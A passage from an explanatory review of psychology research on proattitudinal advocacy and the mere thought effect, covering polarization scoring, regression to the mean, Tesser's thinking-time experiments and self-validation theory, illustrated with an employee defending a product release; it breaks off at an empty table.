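# Proattitudinal advocacy: how arguing for a view one already holds changes that view

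## Proattitudinal advocacy: terms, measures and rival explanations

Proattitudinal advocacy is arguing for a position that one already accepts, wholly or in part. Examples include a politician defending a party line and a person posting in favour of a cause they half support. Counterattitudinal advocacy is arguing for a position one rejects. Psychologists have run far more experiments on counterattitudinal advocacy, although Abeywickrama (2020) points out in *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions* that people in daily life mostly argue for what they believe. Research on both kinds concerns self-persuasion, a change in one's view that comes from one's own arguments.

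Suppose an employee who is 70% in favour of releasing her company's new product writes a public defence of the release, as staff at AI companies sometimes do, and leaves out most of her reservations. Afterwards, she may support the release more strongly. Or she may support it as much as before but feel surer that this is the right amount. Or neither may change, but she may dismiss an objection that would have weakened her support before she wrote the defence.

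### Why extremity, certainty and resistance need separate measures

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, from strongly against to strongly for. Its extremity is its distance from the neutral point of the scale, and its certainty is how sure the person is that the attitude is correct. The employee's "70% in favour" could refer to either. It could be a rating 70% of the way from total opposition to total support, or about +1 on a scale from -3 to +3. It could also mean she sees a 70% chance that the release is the right decision, which is closer to a statement of certainty. Experimenters therefore measure an attitude and its certainty with separate questions. Abeywickrama asked students how far they agreed with a carbon emissions policy, and then how certain and how confident they were of that attitude.

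The answers do not always change together. In those Melbourne studies, the average advocate moved back toward neutral while average certainty rose. Velez and Liu (2024) found similar differences between measures in *Confronting Core Issues*, where people read arguments instead of writing them. They asked participants which political positions mattered most to them and had a language model write material aimed at those positions. In one experiment, a mixture of arguments for and against lowered certainty but did not change attitude strength. In another, a longer counterargument lowered strength but did not change certainty.

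Resistance to later counterarguments needs its own test, because greater certainty does not always increase it. In the three experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, raising people's certainty made one-sided attitudes harder to change and mixed ones easier to change. A 70% supporter could be mildly positive with little against the release, or she could have strong reasons on both sides. In the second case, a defence that makes her surer could also make her easier to persuade out of her view. Whether the defence is public may matter too, so Gopinath and Nyer (2009), in *The Effect of Public Commitment on Resistance to Persuasion*, treat resistance as an outcome and certainty as one of several possible influences on it.

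### Silent thought, listing reasons and arguing to an audience

Experiments in this field fall into separate traditions according to the setting in which people produce reasons. In studies of silent thought, participants think about something briefly without speaking, writing or receiving new information. Their attitudes often move further in the direction they already had, which psychologists call the mere thought effect. In reason-listing studies, participants write down why they hold a view, with no one to convince. In advocacy studies, they try to persuade a real or imagined audience.

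These differences could easily change the outcome. Someone who thinks silently can stop at a vague sense of being right, but someone who lists reasons may discover that they have few. Advocates also have a motive to leave out weak points, which invites biased argument search, in which a person finds more arguments for their own side than for the other and doesn't correct for the imbalance. Advocates judge their own performance too. Thought confidence, which is how valid a person believes their own thoughts or arguments are, could make their attitude more extreme if the arguments seem good and more moderate if they seem thin.

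Group discussion is a poor setting for studying proattitudinal advocacy. Members hear one another's arguments, so, as Abeywickrama notes, researchers cannot separate self-persuasion from ordinary persuasion.

An advocate also states her position repeatedly, so a rival explanation is that repetition alone may change her view, without any effect of the arguments. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more extreme, partly because people's evaluations of things can polarize after mere repeated exposure to them. If that is correct, an employee who said "I support the release" twenty times might move as far as one who wrote twenty sentences of argument. To separate the effect of repetition from that of argument, an experimenter needs a comparison group that states its position repeatedly without giving reasons.

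Cognitive dissonance, the usual explanation for why people change their views after arguing against themselves, does little to explain change after arguing for one's own side. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I oppose higher tuition fees" and "I have just chosen to write in favour of them", and a person can reduce it by coming to like the fees a little more. An employee who defends a release she supports has no such inconsistency, so the theory gives no clear reason to expect her view to change. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper relied on this in 1983, when they used an essay for the writer's own side as a control condition free of dissonance. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, but used a neutral essay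 as the control because writing for one's own side may itself strengthen the attitude. They did not find the effect dissonance theorists expect, a significant difference between people who had a choice about writing against their own view and people who had little. Attitudes after essays against the writer's own view did differ from attitudes after neutral ones. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data and found that writers moved toward the view they had argued only if they reported high freedom of choice, but this finding relies on self-reports, and those who felt free may have differed in other ways. Dissonance might still arise when people only partly agree with what they argue. Everyone has a latitude of acceptance, a range of positions they find acceptable besides their own, and a 70% supporter who writes that the release carries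 no risk at all may be arguing for a position outside that range.

Other explanations don't require inconsistency. Psychologists first proposed biased argument search for counterattitudinal advocacy, under the name "biased scanning", but it applies equally well to someone arguing for her own view. So does self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior.

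### Scoring polarization

Polarization here means that one person's attitude moves further in the direction it already had, not that two camps move apart, as the word usually means in political commentary. Depolarization is movement back toward neutral. Abeywickrama measured attitudes on a scale from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), with 0 as neutral. The polarization score is the number of points a person moved, positive if they moved further out on their original side and negative if they moved the other way.

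| First answer | Second answer | Raw change | Polarization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| -3 | -1 | +2 | -2 |
| -1 | -3 | -2 | +2 |
| +1 | -2 | -3 | -3 |

Raw change alone is a misleading measure of polarization. The mild supporter who becomes a strong one and the strong opponent who softens both move up two points, but only the supporter has polarized. Comparing distances from zero would also mislead, because it would count the person in the last row, who goes from a supporter of strength 1 to an opponent of strength 2, as having polarized by one point.

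People who start at 0 have no initial leaning to strengthen, and Abeywickrama excluded them from the analysis because the side they argued for was not clearly their own. There is also a conceptual reason to exclude them. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* treats a shift from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, whereas a shift from neutral to moderate might better count as articulating a position.

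The score requires each person to answer both before and after advocating. Some experimenters measure attitudes only afterwards and compare groups. That can show that one kind of advocacy leaves people more favourable than another, but it cannot show which way anyone moved, because one group may have gone up, the other down, or both. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide a difference by the standard deviation and call the result a standardized effect. A one-point difference with a standard deviation of two points is a standardized effect of 0.5. Vaidis and colleagues cite averages of 0.43 and 0.30 for social psychology as a whole. Croyle and Cooper's original result was 2.40, with ten people in each group, and an effect that large from so few people deserves suspicion.

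### People at the end of the scale

Someone who first answers +3, the strongest answer on the scale, can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so their polarization score can only be zero or negative. On a longer scale, the same person might have moved to a more extreme answer. This ceiling effect most affects the people whom many theorists expect to polarize most.

One remedy is to study only people who start with moderate views, as earlier self-persuasion researchers tended to do, but this leaves advocates with extreme views unexamined. Another is to use a better measure. Velez and Liu replaced a single seven-point question with several items on extremity, added a separate scale for how far people would defend their attitude, and then detected polarization that they had not found in their earlier experiments. The new measures alone do not explain this difference, because Velez and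 Liu had also made the counterarguments much more hostile. When they used the new measures with milder counterarguments, they detected no change in attitude strength.

### Regression to the mean

Ask people the same question twice and their answers will differ a little, through mood, inattention or a slip of the mouse. Those who gave the most extreme answers the first time include a disproportionate number whom chance had pushed outward, and chance is unlikely to push the same people outward again. As a group they will come back toward the average even if nothing has happened to them. The rule is

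expected second distance from the mean = first distance × retest correlation,

where the retest correlation says how closely second answers track first ones among people whom no one has tried to influence. Trochim, in *Regression to the Mean*, gives a simple case. In a population with an average of 50, a group that scores 30 on a first test stands 20 points below the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 it should score about 40 on the second, a gain of ten points that no one caused. The rule in this form assumes that answers are equally spread out on both occasions. If they are not, one multiplies by the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first, as Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, set out.

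Suppose the average attitude to a release is 0 and the retest correlation is 0.8. People who first answer +3 should average +2.4 the second time, which gives a polarization score of -0.6. People who first answer +1 should average +0.8, which gives a score of -0.2. An experimenter who had asked them to write a defence between the two measurements might conclude that arguing moderates people's attitudes, especially extreme ones.

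Regression to the mean pulls scores toward the population average, which need not be the neutral point. If the average in a company is +2, employees who first score +1 should average about +1.2 when measured again, and this shift would look like polarization.

Regression to the mean can still bias the polarization score when a study includes everyone, extreme and moderate alike. The average of the whole population does not regress, but the score does, because it groups people by the side they first took, and that first answer is partly due to chance. With a population average of 0, a correlation of 0.9 between first and second answers, and first answers that lie two points from neutral on average, the mean score would be -0.2 without any persuasion, even if the second answers were as spread out as the first.

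Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look convincingly like conformity. They had 13 students rate 280 photographs of faces and told them that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again. In a standard analysis, they appeared to conform to the unseen group ratings. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the first ratings into account.

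The cleanest solution is a control group that does not argue. The experimenter randomly assigns people to write a defence or do something unrelated, and measures both groups' attitudes before and after. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) explains that random assignment means regression should affect both groups equally, so the difference between them is the effect of arguing. If advocates who began at +3 end at an average of +2.6 and comparable non-advocates end at +2.4, advocacy has left attitudes 0.2 points more extreme than they would otherwise have been, even though both averages fell. The unrelated task has to be absorbing enough to keep people from thinking about the issue, because silent thought may polarize them too. A control group also does not remove the scale's ceiling, because an advocate who starts at +3 still cannot choose a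 higher number.

### When greater confidence is reasonable

A well-controlled experiment can establish that advocates became more certain, but whether the extra certainty is justified depends on where it came from.

Suppose the employee, while writing, remembers a safety test that played no part in her original judgement. She thinks its result was twice as likely if the release is a good idea as if it is a bad one. Her odds that the release is a good idea should then rise from 7:3 (70%) to 14:3 (about 82%). She is right to be more confident even though she has received no new information, because people rarely have everything they know in mind when they first give an opinion.

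Now suppose the test was already among her reasons for saying 70%. Writing about it makes it vivid and persuasive again, so she moves to 82% as before, but this time she has counted the same evidence twice. A third pass would take her to about 90% without any new evidence. Advocacy seems well suited to produce this error, because a good advocate keeps returning to the best points.

One-sided sampling is harder to notice, since each item she recalls may be both relevant and new. Suppose she could recall six considerations for the release and four of similar weight against it. In an hour spent on the defence, she recalls five of the six and one of the four. If she treats these as a fair sample of what there is to say, the considerations seem to favour the release five to one. It is reasonable to look for supporting arguments when preparing a defence, but she makes a mistake if she later forgets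 that this is what she was looking for. She should expect to find some, and should gain confidence only if they are more numerous or better than she expected. If an hour of looking yields only two weak points, she has grounds to become less sure.

These cases produce the same rise on a nine-point certainty scale. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask people beforehand which considerations they had already weighed, or choose questions with answers that can be checked later.

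## Thinking about a view without new information: Tesser's experiments

Most research on silent thought goes back to Abraham Tesser, a social psychologist at the University of Georgia, and a series of short laboratory experiments in the 1970s. In the earliest, Sadler and Tesser (1973) played participants a recording of a partner who either complimented or criticized them. Ford (2007) writes in *Attitude Change and Need for Cognition* that participants rated the partner, then either thought about the partner or did something distracting, and then rated the partner again. Although they had learned nothing new about the partner, those who had thought liked the pleasant partner more, and the unpleasant partner less, than the distracted participants did.

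Tesser and Conlee (1975) then varied how long people thought about political and social issues and news photographs. Gladding (2008), in *Structure on Attitude Polarization*, reports that polarization rose steadily between 30 and 90 seconds of thought and rose by more between 90 and 180 seconds. The second interval is 30 seconds longer, so the larger rise doesn't necessarily mean that the process speeds up. Because polarization rose with thinking time, the distraction task is less likely to have produced the whole effect, for example by making people forget why they liked or disliked something. Three minutes is still much shorter than the hours someone might spend publicly defending a decision.

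In the next experiment, Tesser (1976) had participants judge paintings from pictures. Some then thought about the paintings with the pictures still in the room, others did so with the pictures gone, and the rest did a distracting task. Attitudes polarized most when the pictures were gone, less when they were still visible, and least after distraction. Tesser called the visible picture a reality constraint, because a person who starts to remember a painting as hideous can look up and see that it is only dull. Someone thinking about a product her company has not yet released has no such check, because most of what would prove her right or wrong has not happened.

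### Four adjectives or eight

In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) tested the idea that thought may polarize people's attitudes because they come up with further points that fit their first impression. If so, people should polarize more when they start with few facts, since a short description leaves more to fill in.

Sixty-four students read 30 descriptions of fictitious people and rated how much they liked each person on a scale from -7 to +7. The descriptions had four adjectives each for half the students and eight for the other half. For each student, the experimenters then picked two people rated +3 or +4 and two rated -3 or -4, which left plenty of room for more extreme answers. The student reread a description, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general knowledge questions, and then rated the person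 again.

When students thought about their attitudes, 52% of the attitudes became more extreme, compared with 39% when students were distracted. Nearly half of the attitudes they thought about stayed the same or moved back toward neutral. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The standardized effect was about 0.5, but with 32 students in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.

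Almost all of this difference came from the short descriptions. With four adjectives, ratings moved 0.53 points away from neutral after thought and 0.34 points toward neutral after distraction. With eight, they moved about 0.13 points toward neutral in both groups. Tesser and Cowan had chosen the descriptions based on their first ratings, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the movement toward neutral. The 0.87-point gap between thinkers and distracted students is therefore a better estimate of the effect than the thinkers' movement alone.

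The percentages also need careful reading because they ignore the size of each change. Tesser and Cowan scored each attitude 1 if it had polarized and 0 if it had not, so a student who moved one point back toward neutral counted the same as one who moved six. If thinking only made ratings more erratic, in both directions, it could still raise this score. Tesser and Cowan preferred the score because it had detected effects more reliably than the average in three earlier experiments, where a few large reversals had distorted the average. With four adjectives, the average movements show the same pattern as the percentages, so erratic ratings cannot fully explain that result.

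The people in the descriptions were invented, so the students could not have remembered further facts about them, the way the employee remembered her safety test. In those 90 seconds the students could add only what they inferred from the adjectives, yet their attitudes still became more extreme.

### How thought could change the attitude

Tesser's explanation, which he set out in full in 1978, begins with a schema, an organised body of knowledge about a subject that includes expectations about which qualities usually go together. A person thinking about something draws on the schema for points that fit the impression she already has. Ford gives the example of a group whose members are warm, intelligent and hard-working. Someone who thinks about them may add that they are probably also diligent, strong and kind. If she then hears that they are selfish, she may take this to mean that they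 are absorbed in their work and like to get credit for it, or she may ignore it because it doesn't fit. Her attitude depends on what she believes about the group, so as her beliefs become more favourable, her attitude does too.

The employee who mildly supports a release illustrates the same process. Suppose her attitude is the average of the thoughts she has in mind, each scored from -3 to +3.

| Thought about the release | Before | After | What happened |
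|---|---|---|---|
| Trial users found the product useful | +3 | +3 | no change |
| It will save customers time | +2 | +2 | no change |
| The company needs the revenue | +2 | +2 | no change |
| The launch date is very close | -1 | +1 | she now takes the date as a sign that the team is confident |
| A safety reviewer had doubts | -1 | (gone) | she decides that this reviewer always has doubts |
| A release will bring useful feedback | (absent) | +2 | she thinks of it for the first time |
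| **Average** | **+1** | **+2** | |

She has gone from mild to fairly strong support without receiving any new information. Adding only the thought about feedback would have raised her average to about 1.2, reinterpreting only the launch date would have raised it to 1.4, and dropping only the reviewer's doubts would have raised it to 1.5. This ranking depends on treating attitudes as averages, because a new supporting thought would count for more if they were sums.

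The experimental support for these steps is uneven. Sadler and Tesser asked participants to list their thoughts about the partner. Those who had been free to think listed more thoughts that fitted their attitude than the distracted participants did, but just as many that went against it. This supports the idea that people add consistent thoughts, but gives no evidence that they drop inconsistent ones. Tesser and Cowan asked for similar lists in the adjective experiment and found no differences, whether they counted all the thoughts or only the consistent ones. They blamed the method, because students had written the lists after the second rating and without a time limit. The distracted students reported that their feelings changed while they wrote, so the listing may have given them the thinking time they had missed. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for added thoughts in the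 adjective experiment is still indirect, since it comes from the ratings and from what students later said about their own thinking.

Tesser and Cowan tested reinterpretation in 1977 by putting ambiguous adjectives among clear ones. By Gladding's account, they found that people read the ambiguous ones favourably when they described a likeable person and unfavourably when they described a dislikeable one. Gladding's main evidence that people discard contrary points is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty found fault with whichever of two studies contradicted them. However, those participants were reading new evidence, so the experiment does not show that people discard contrary points when thinking without new information.

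In *On the mechanism of thought-induced attitude change*, Valenti and Tesser (1981) asked people to rate how similar descriptions of people or groups were to one another and to a hypothetical ideal. After thinking about one of the descriptions for 90 seconds, people rated it as closer to the ideal than before, while the ideal itself stayed where it was. Thought therefore seems to have changed their picture of the target but not their standard. Tesser and Danheiser (1978) told participants that they would either cooperate or compete with a partner. According to Ford, those who expected to cooperate rated both likeable and dislikeable partners more favourably than those who expected to compete. This suggests that a person's role affects which schema she uses, and so whether her thoughts tend to be favourable or unfavourable.

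A simpler possible explanation is repetition, which Downing and colleagues suspect can polarize attitudes even when it is silent. A participant told to concentrate on a disagreeable partner for 90 seconds may do little but think "I don't like him" over and over. The adjective experiment is some evidence against repetition as a complete explanation, because students with eight adjectives had as long to repeat themselves as students with four, yet thinking had no effect on the attitudes of those with eight. Repetition may still contribute. Thought confidence is another possible explanation, since it can change even when the thoughts stay the same.

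Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, suggests how an inference could persist after someone makes it. People are not very good at remembering whether they learned something or inferred it, and they are more likely to confuse the two when the inferred belief resembles what they already believed. A month later, the employee might remember that the launch team is confident but forget that nobody told her so.

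### When thought has little effect or moderates

Tesser's account implies that people with a well-developed schema should polarize more, because they have more to draw on. Tesser and Leone (1977) found this with topics on which American men and women of the time differed in knowledge. According to Lu's summary, thought made women's attitudes more extreme about items of fashion but not about football, and men showed the reverse. Tesser and Leone also found that people polarized more when thinking about individuals than about groups. Millar and Tesser (1986) tested whether people have richer schemas for individuals by asking participants to sort cards, each listing four adjectives, into piles. Participants who believed that the cards described individuals made more piles than those who believed that they described groups.

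The psychologist Patricia Linville had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In one of her experiments, students judged a law school applicant's essay after being told to consider either two or six of its characteristics. Those who considered six gave less extreme judgements. She reasoned that anyone who looks at enough features will find some good and some bad.

Judd and Lusk (1984) offered a way to reconcile the two. In *The Relationship Between Expertise and Evaluative Extremity*, Brauer, Chambres and colleagues (2004) explain that the effect of considering more dimensions depends on whether the dimensions on which a person judges something are correlated in her mind. If they are independent, she can't infer from a product's usefulness whether it is safe, and the more dimensions she considers, the more mixed her judgment becomes. If they are highly correlated, she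 expects a useful product also to be safe, profitable and good for the company's reputation, so each further dimension strengthens the same judgment.

A little arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each dimension contributes either +2 or -2, and that everyone starts from a neutral impression that counts as one further item worth 0. The evaluation is then

evaluation = sum of the contributions / (number of dimensions + 1).

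With a single dimension, the evaluation is +1 or -1. With four perfectly correlated dimensions, all the contributions have the same sign, and the evaluation is +1.6 or -1.6. With four independent dimensions, favourable and unfavourable contributions partly cancel, and the average distance from neutral across all combinations is 0.6. The same increase in knowledge therefore makes a person more extreme if the dimensions are perfectly correlated and, on average, more moderate if they are independent.

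Millar and Tesser answered Linville in a similar way. In their 1986 experiments, as Lu reports them, more complex schemas led to greater polarization only when people were highly committed to the schema, and commitment worked by making the schema's dimensions more correlated. For someone who defends decisions as part of her job, commitment may matter more than how much she knows. If taking a side makes her see safety, usefulness and profit as going together, later thought about any one of them will tend to push her the same way. But Millar and Tesser studied judgements of people described on cards, and commitment to an employer's decision could well work differently.

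Chaiken and Yates (1985) studied how agreement between feelings and beliefs affects polarization, with capital punishment as one of their topics. Someone who finds executions repellent may believe that they do no good, in which case feeling and belief agree, or that they deter murder, in which case they conflict. Thinking about the topic polarized people whose feelings and beliefs agreed, but not people whose feelings and beliefs conflicted. This makes sense on Tesser's account, because a conflicted person has no single first impression for new thoughts to fit. So if two employees both rate the release +1, one who is mildly pleased by it and believes it is mildly useful is more likely to polarize than one who is excited by it but worried about most of what she knows.

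Examining one's reasons can reverse the effect. Tesser, Leone and Clary (1978) asked some people who were afraid of public speaking to think about it and others to explain what lay behind their fear. When they gave a short speech, those who had explained their fear were less afraid than both those who had only thought about public speaking and people who had done neither. Tesser calls this a process constraint. The proposed explanation is that people who trace a belief to its source sometimes find that the source is poor. Listing reasons for an opinion is more like explaining a fear than like thinking silently.

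Lu mentions two other influences that make the experiments more like advocacy. The mere thought effect is weaker when people are motivated to defend their attitude, which Cialdini and colleagues studied in 1973, and it can be weaker when they know their audience's views, as Tetlock found in 1983. Private thought may therefore be a poor model for how people think in the hour before they meet critics, though a better one for how they think on the way home afterwards.

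Polarization also depends on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When experimenters tell people to think, those who enjoy it polarize less than those who do not. When experimenters only give them time, those who enjoy it polarize more, plausibly because they use the time to think while the others let their minds wander. The second finding is more relevant outside the laboratory, where nobody tells people to think.

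### What this implies for experts

Experts know many facts, which should leave less room for new inferences, judging by the results with the eight-adjective descriptions. They also have well-developed schemas, which should make inferences easier. Judd and Lusk's distinction suggests that the number of facts and the size of the schema are not enough to predict how readily experts make new inferences, which also depends on how their knowledge is organised.

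Brauer and colleagues compared people who know equally much about a subject but use that knowledge differently. They recruited 20 local politicians, 20 political journalists and 20 sports journalists in a French city. The politicians had to take sides, while the political journalists worked for a regional newspaper that expected them to analyse proposals without giving their own opinions. On a test of political knowledge, the politicians and political journalists scored almost the same, 2.19 and 2.15, well above the sports journalists' 1.14.

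All three groups rated ten national politicians on a scale that extended 13.5 points either side of the midpoint. On average, the local politicians' ratings were 7.2 points from the midpoint, the sports journalists' 6.8 and the political journalists' 5.5. The standardized difference between the local politicians and the political journalists was about 0.8. The local politicians also gave the most extreme ratings of ten policy statements, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

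Participants then sorted the national politicians into groups by criteria they chose themselves, and rated each politician on each criterion. The local politicians used about three criteria and the political journalists about five. The local politicians' criteria were also more correlated, so a national politician who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. Across all three groups of participants, people whose criteria were more correlated gave more extreme ratings (a correlation of 0.40), although only about half the participants had named enough criteria for this analysis. The number of criteria did not predict how extreme the ratings were.

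This fits Judd and Lusk and suggests that taking sides for a living is associated with a more one-dimensional view of the subject, but it doesn't show that taking sides produces that view. People who already see politics as a single contest between good and bad may be more likely to stand for office. The groups also differed in participation, with 90% of the journalists agreeing to take part but only about 30% of the politicians. An earlier study by Brauer and colleagues found that knowledge was associated with more moderate views among antique dealers and more extreme views among chess players. When they repeated the antiques part with some changes, knowledge was no longer associated with moderation, and they couldn't explain why.

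A safety engineer and a spokesperson at the same company might know the same facts about a release but be affected differently by an evening of thinking about it. If the engineer treats the test results, the revenue and the schedule as separate questions, more thought should tend to turn up more considerations on both sides. The spokesperson may have come to treat them as parts of one case. But participants in Brauer's study were not asked to think and then answer again, so the study did not test the prediction that the engineer's and the spokesperson's views would move in opposite directions.

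### Later tests of the effect

Psychologists have reported the mere thought effect many times, but much of the record comes from people who worked together. The repetitions of the thinking-time and painting results that Gladding cites are all by Christopher Leone and co-authors, and Leone had worked with Tesser in 1977 and 1978. This is no reason to distrust any single result, but fewer independent groups have checked the effect than the number of publications suggests.

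Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, ran a larger test online with 204 people at the University of Connecticut. They thought about alcohol or non-organic food, analysed their reasons for their attitude to it, or did a distracting task. On a scale combining several questions, thought polarized attitudes slightly and reason analysis depolarized them slightly. On single questions, both thought and reason analysis polarized women's attitudes unless the women had first done a task meant to activate their schema, in which case both depolarized them. Neither had much effect on men. The women's results go against Tesser's account, which implies that an active schema should increase polarization, but Min could not tell whether the pattern was real or an accident of sampling or measurement.

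In *Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree*, Rebollar (2022) asked people online to attribute personality traits to supporters or opponents of legal abortion. A comparison group wrote synonyms for traits that the experimenter supplied. Afterwards, those who had attributed traits felt more positive about people who agreed with them and more negative about people who disagreed. This resembles Tesser and Cowan's result, in that people judged others more extremely after filling in details of their character. However, it concerns attitudes to the people on each side and does not show whether anyone's view of abortion itself changed.

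None of these experiments is a large replication of the original effect with a preregistered design and analysis, meaning one fixed in advance. Small studies that just reach significance tend to overstate effects, because journals are less likely to publish those that don't reach it. The true effect of a minute or two of thought may therefore well be below the 0.5 that Tesser and Cowan's figures imply. If it were 0.3, an experimenter would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas Tesser and Cowan had 32.

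## Confidence in one's own thoughts: Clarkson, Tormala and Leone's experiments

Tesser explained the mere thought effect by changes in what people think. In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (2011), Clarkson, Tormala and Leone proposed that time to think also changes how much people trust their thoughts. An employee with four reasons for supporting a release could go over them for three minutes without thinking of a fifth and still end up more strongly in favour, because the four now seem sounder. In their view, extra time brings more supporting thoughts and, separately, more confidence, and both make the attitude more extreme.

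### The self-validation hypothesis

The idea comes from research on persuasive messages. In 2002 Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed the self-validation hypothesis, which holds that a thought affects a person's attitude only as far as she trusts it. Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, distinguish a thought about the subject, such as "this product will save people time", from a thought about that thought, such as "I'm fairly sure that's right". People mentally discard thoughts they doubt, so someone could list many points in favour of a release and remain lukewarm about it. Trusting a thought can mean believing it is correct or feeling good about it.

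If this is right, confidence should magnify whatever a person is thinking, favourable or not. Briñol and Petty describe experiments in which people nodded or shook their heads in response to a message. Nodding made people more persuaded when the arguments were strong and their thoughts mostly favourable, but less persuaded when the arguments were weak and their thoughts mostly unfavourable. If nodding simply put people in an agreeable mood, it should have made them more persuaded in both cases. Briñol and Petty report the same pattern for sitting upright instead of slumping, and for feeling happy or powerful.

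In another experiment, people read strong arguments for phosphate detergents and only afterwards learned who had supplied them. Those told it was a government consumer agency were more confident in their thoughts and more persuaded than those told it was a phosphate manufacturer. The source could not have affected what they thought while reading, although they could still have reconsidered the arguments afterwards.

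These experiments have an advantage over most research on confidence because the experimenters changed people's confidence instead of just measuring it. But Briñol and Petty worked on all of them. Participants were also reacting to other people's arguments, so the experiments don't directly test whether confidence works the same way when people think without a message or write the message themselves.

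An advocate's confidence can therefore rise for reasons unconnected with the quality of her arguments. A spokesperson who feels powerful on stage may come to trust her case more, but if she is thinking about her doubts at that moment, the same feeling should strengthen the doubts. *Self validation theory* (2023), which applies the hypothesis to performance, suggests preparation as another possible source of confidence for researchers to study. Spending a day preparing a defence might itself make the arguments feel more reliable.

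### Two people with the same five thoughts

Suppose Nadia and Paul both work on a release and list the same four thoughts in favour of it and one against. Each favourable thought counts +1 and the unfavourable one counts -1. Each person's confidence in a thought runs from 0 (no trust in it) to 1 (complete trust). As an illustration, and not as a formula that anyone has fitted to data, let

attitude = sum of (value of each thought × confidence in it).

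| Thought about the release | Value | Nadia's confidence | Paul's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial users found the product useful | +1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It will save customers time | +1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The company needs the revenue | +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A release will bring useful feedback | +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A safety reviewer had doubts | -1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Confidence-weighted sum** | | **+3.1** | **+1.0** |

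When their confidence in their thoughts is included, Nadia's support is about three times as strong as Paul's. Counting their thoughts alone would suggest that they hold the same attitude, since each has three more thoughts in favour than against.

The same sum shows how a person's attitude could polarize without any new thoughts. If Paul's confidence in all five thoughts, including the reviewer's doubts, rises by a quarter, his attitude goes from +1.0 to +1.25. Someone whose thoughts were mostly unfavourable would become more negative.

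This result depends on using a sum. If attitudes are averages of thoughts weighted by confidence, Paul's attitude is about +0.38 both before and after, because raising every weight by the same proportion leaves an average unchanged. He would then polarize only if his confidence grew proportionally more in the favourable thoughts than in the unfavourable one. That could easily happen to an advocate, who has to present the favourable thoughts as convincing and has no reason to do the same for the reviewer's doubts. An experimenter who asks only about people's overall confidence in their thoughts cannot tell whether thinking made them surer of all their thoughts or only of those on their own side.

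### When people have too long to think

In their first experiment, Clarkson, Tormala and Leone found that thought confidence contributed independently to the effect of thinking time on attitude extremity. In the second, they found that the usual effect reversed for people who had too much time to think. Further time made these people's attitudes less extreme, and changes in thought confidence accounted for the reversal. In the third, they linked the reversal to people having difficulty retrieving thoughts when they had too much time.

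Tesser and Conlee found polarization still growing at 180 seconds, so the turning point presumably comes later than that for the kinds of subject they used. It probably comes sooner for a subject that a person has little to say about.

The proposed explanation is that people use up the supporting thoughts that come easily and then have to search for more. They take the difficulty as a sign that their case is weaker than it seemed, and trust all their thoughts less. If Nadia's confidence in each of her thoughts fell by half while she searched for another argument, her attitude would drop from +3.1 to about +1.6, even though she had thought of no new objections to the release.

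Tesser's account could explain a reversal differently. A person who has run out of supporting thoughts may start to think of opposing ones, and her attitude would then moderate because her thoughts had changed. If she struggles to think of supporting thoughts but thinks of no opposing ones, the self-validation hypothesis implies that her attitude should still moderate, while Tesser's account gives no reason to expect this.

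Opposing thoughts do not always moderate attitudes either. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information*, found that fear of being wrong led people to dwell on thoughts that went against their attitude. Their attitudes then polarized or moderated depending on how confident they were in those thoughts. Under the self-validation hypothesis, people who trust the opposing thoughts should become more moderate, while people who doubt them can dismiss them and may become more extreme. A worried employee who spends an evening thinking about everything that could go wrong with a release might therefore end up more in favour of it if each worry seems flimsy once she puts it into words.

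### Struggling to produce arguments

The idea that people draw conclusions from mental strain is older than the self-validation hypothesis. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some people for six examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for twelve. According to Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, although they had more evidence of assertiveness. Schwarz and colleagues argued that people took the difficulty of the task as a sign that they could not be very assertive.

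Michaela Wänke and two colleagues found something similar with arguments in 1996. According to Müller, van Someren and colleagues, in *Helping made easy*, people who produced three arguments for or against something moved further toward the side they had argued than people who produced seven. Wänke's team also had other people read the arguments, which let them rule out weaker arguments as the reason the longer lists had less effect.

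A confidence-weighted sum does not easily explain this result. For seven equally good arguments to add up to less than three, average confidence in each would have to fall by more than 57%. People may lose less confidence than that but draw a conclusion about the whole subject, such as "if there were many good reasons, I would not be struggling to think of them". Or they may average their arguments rather than add them, in which case four more would add little and even a small loss of confidence could outweigh them.

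Müller and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to what people agree to do. They approached students sitting alone in a university restaurant and asked them to write down either two or ten arguments for why it is good to help others. Nearly all of them presumably believed this already, so the task was proattitudinal. A woman who had seemed to be another participant then asked each student to give feedback on her eight-page essay. A control group received the same request without writing anything first. The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 150, some of whom read arguments instead of writing them.

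| What the student did first | Agreed to help, first experiment | Agreed to help, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
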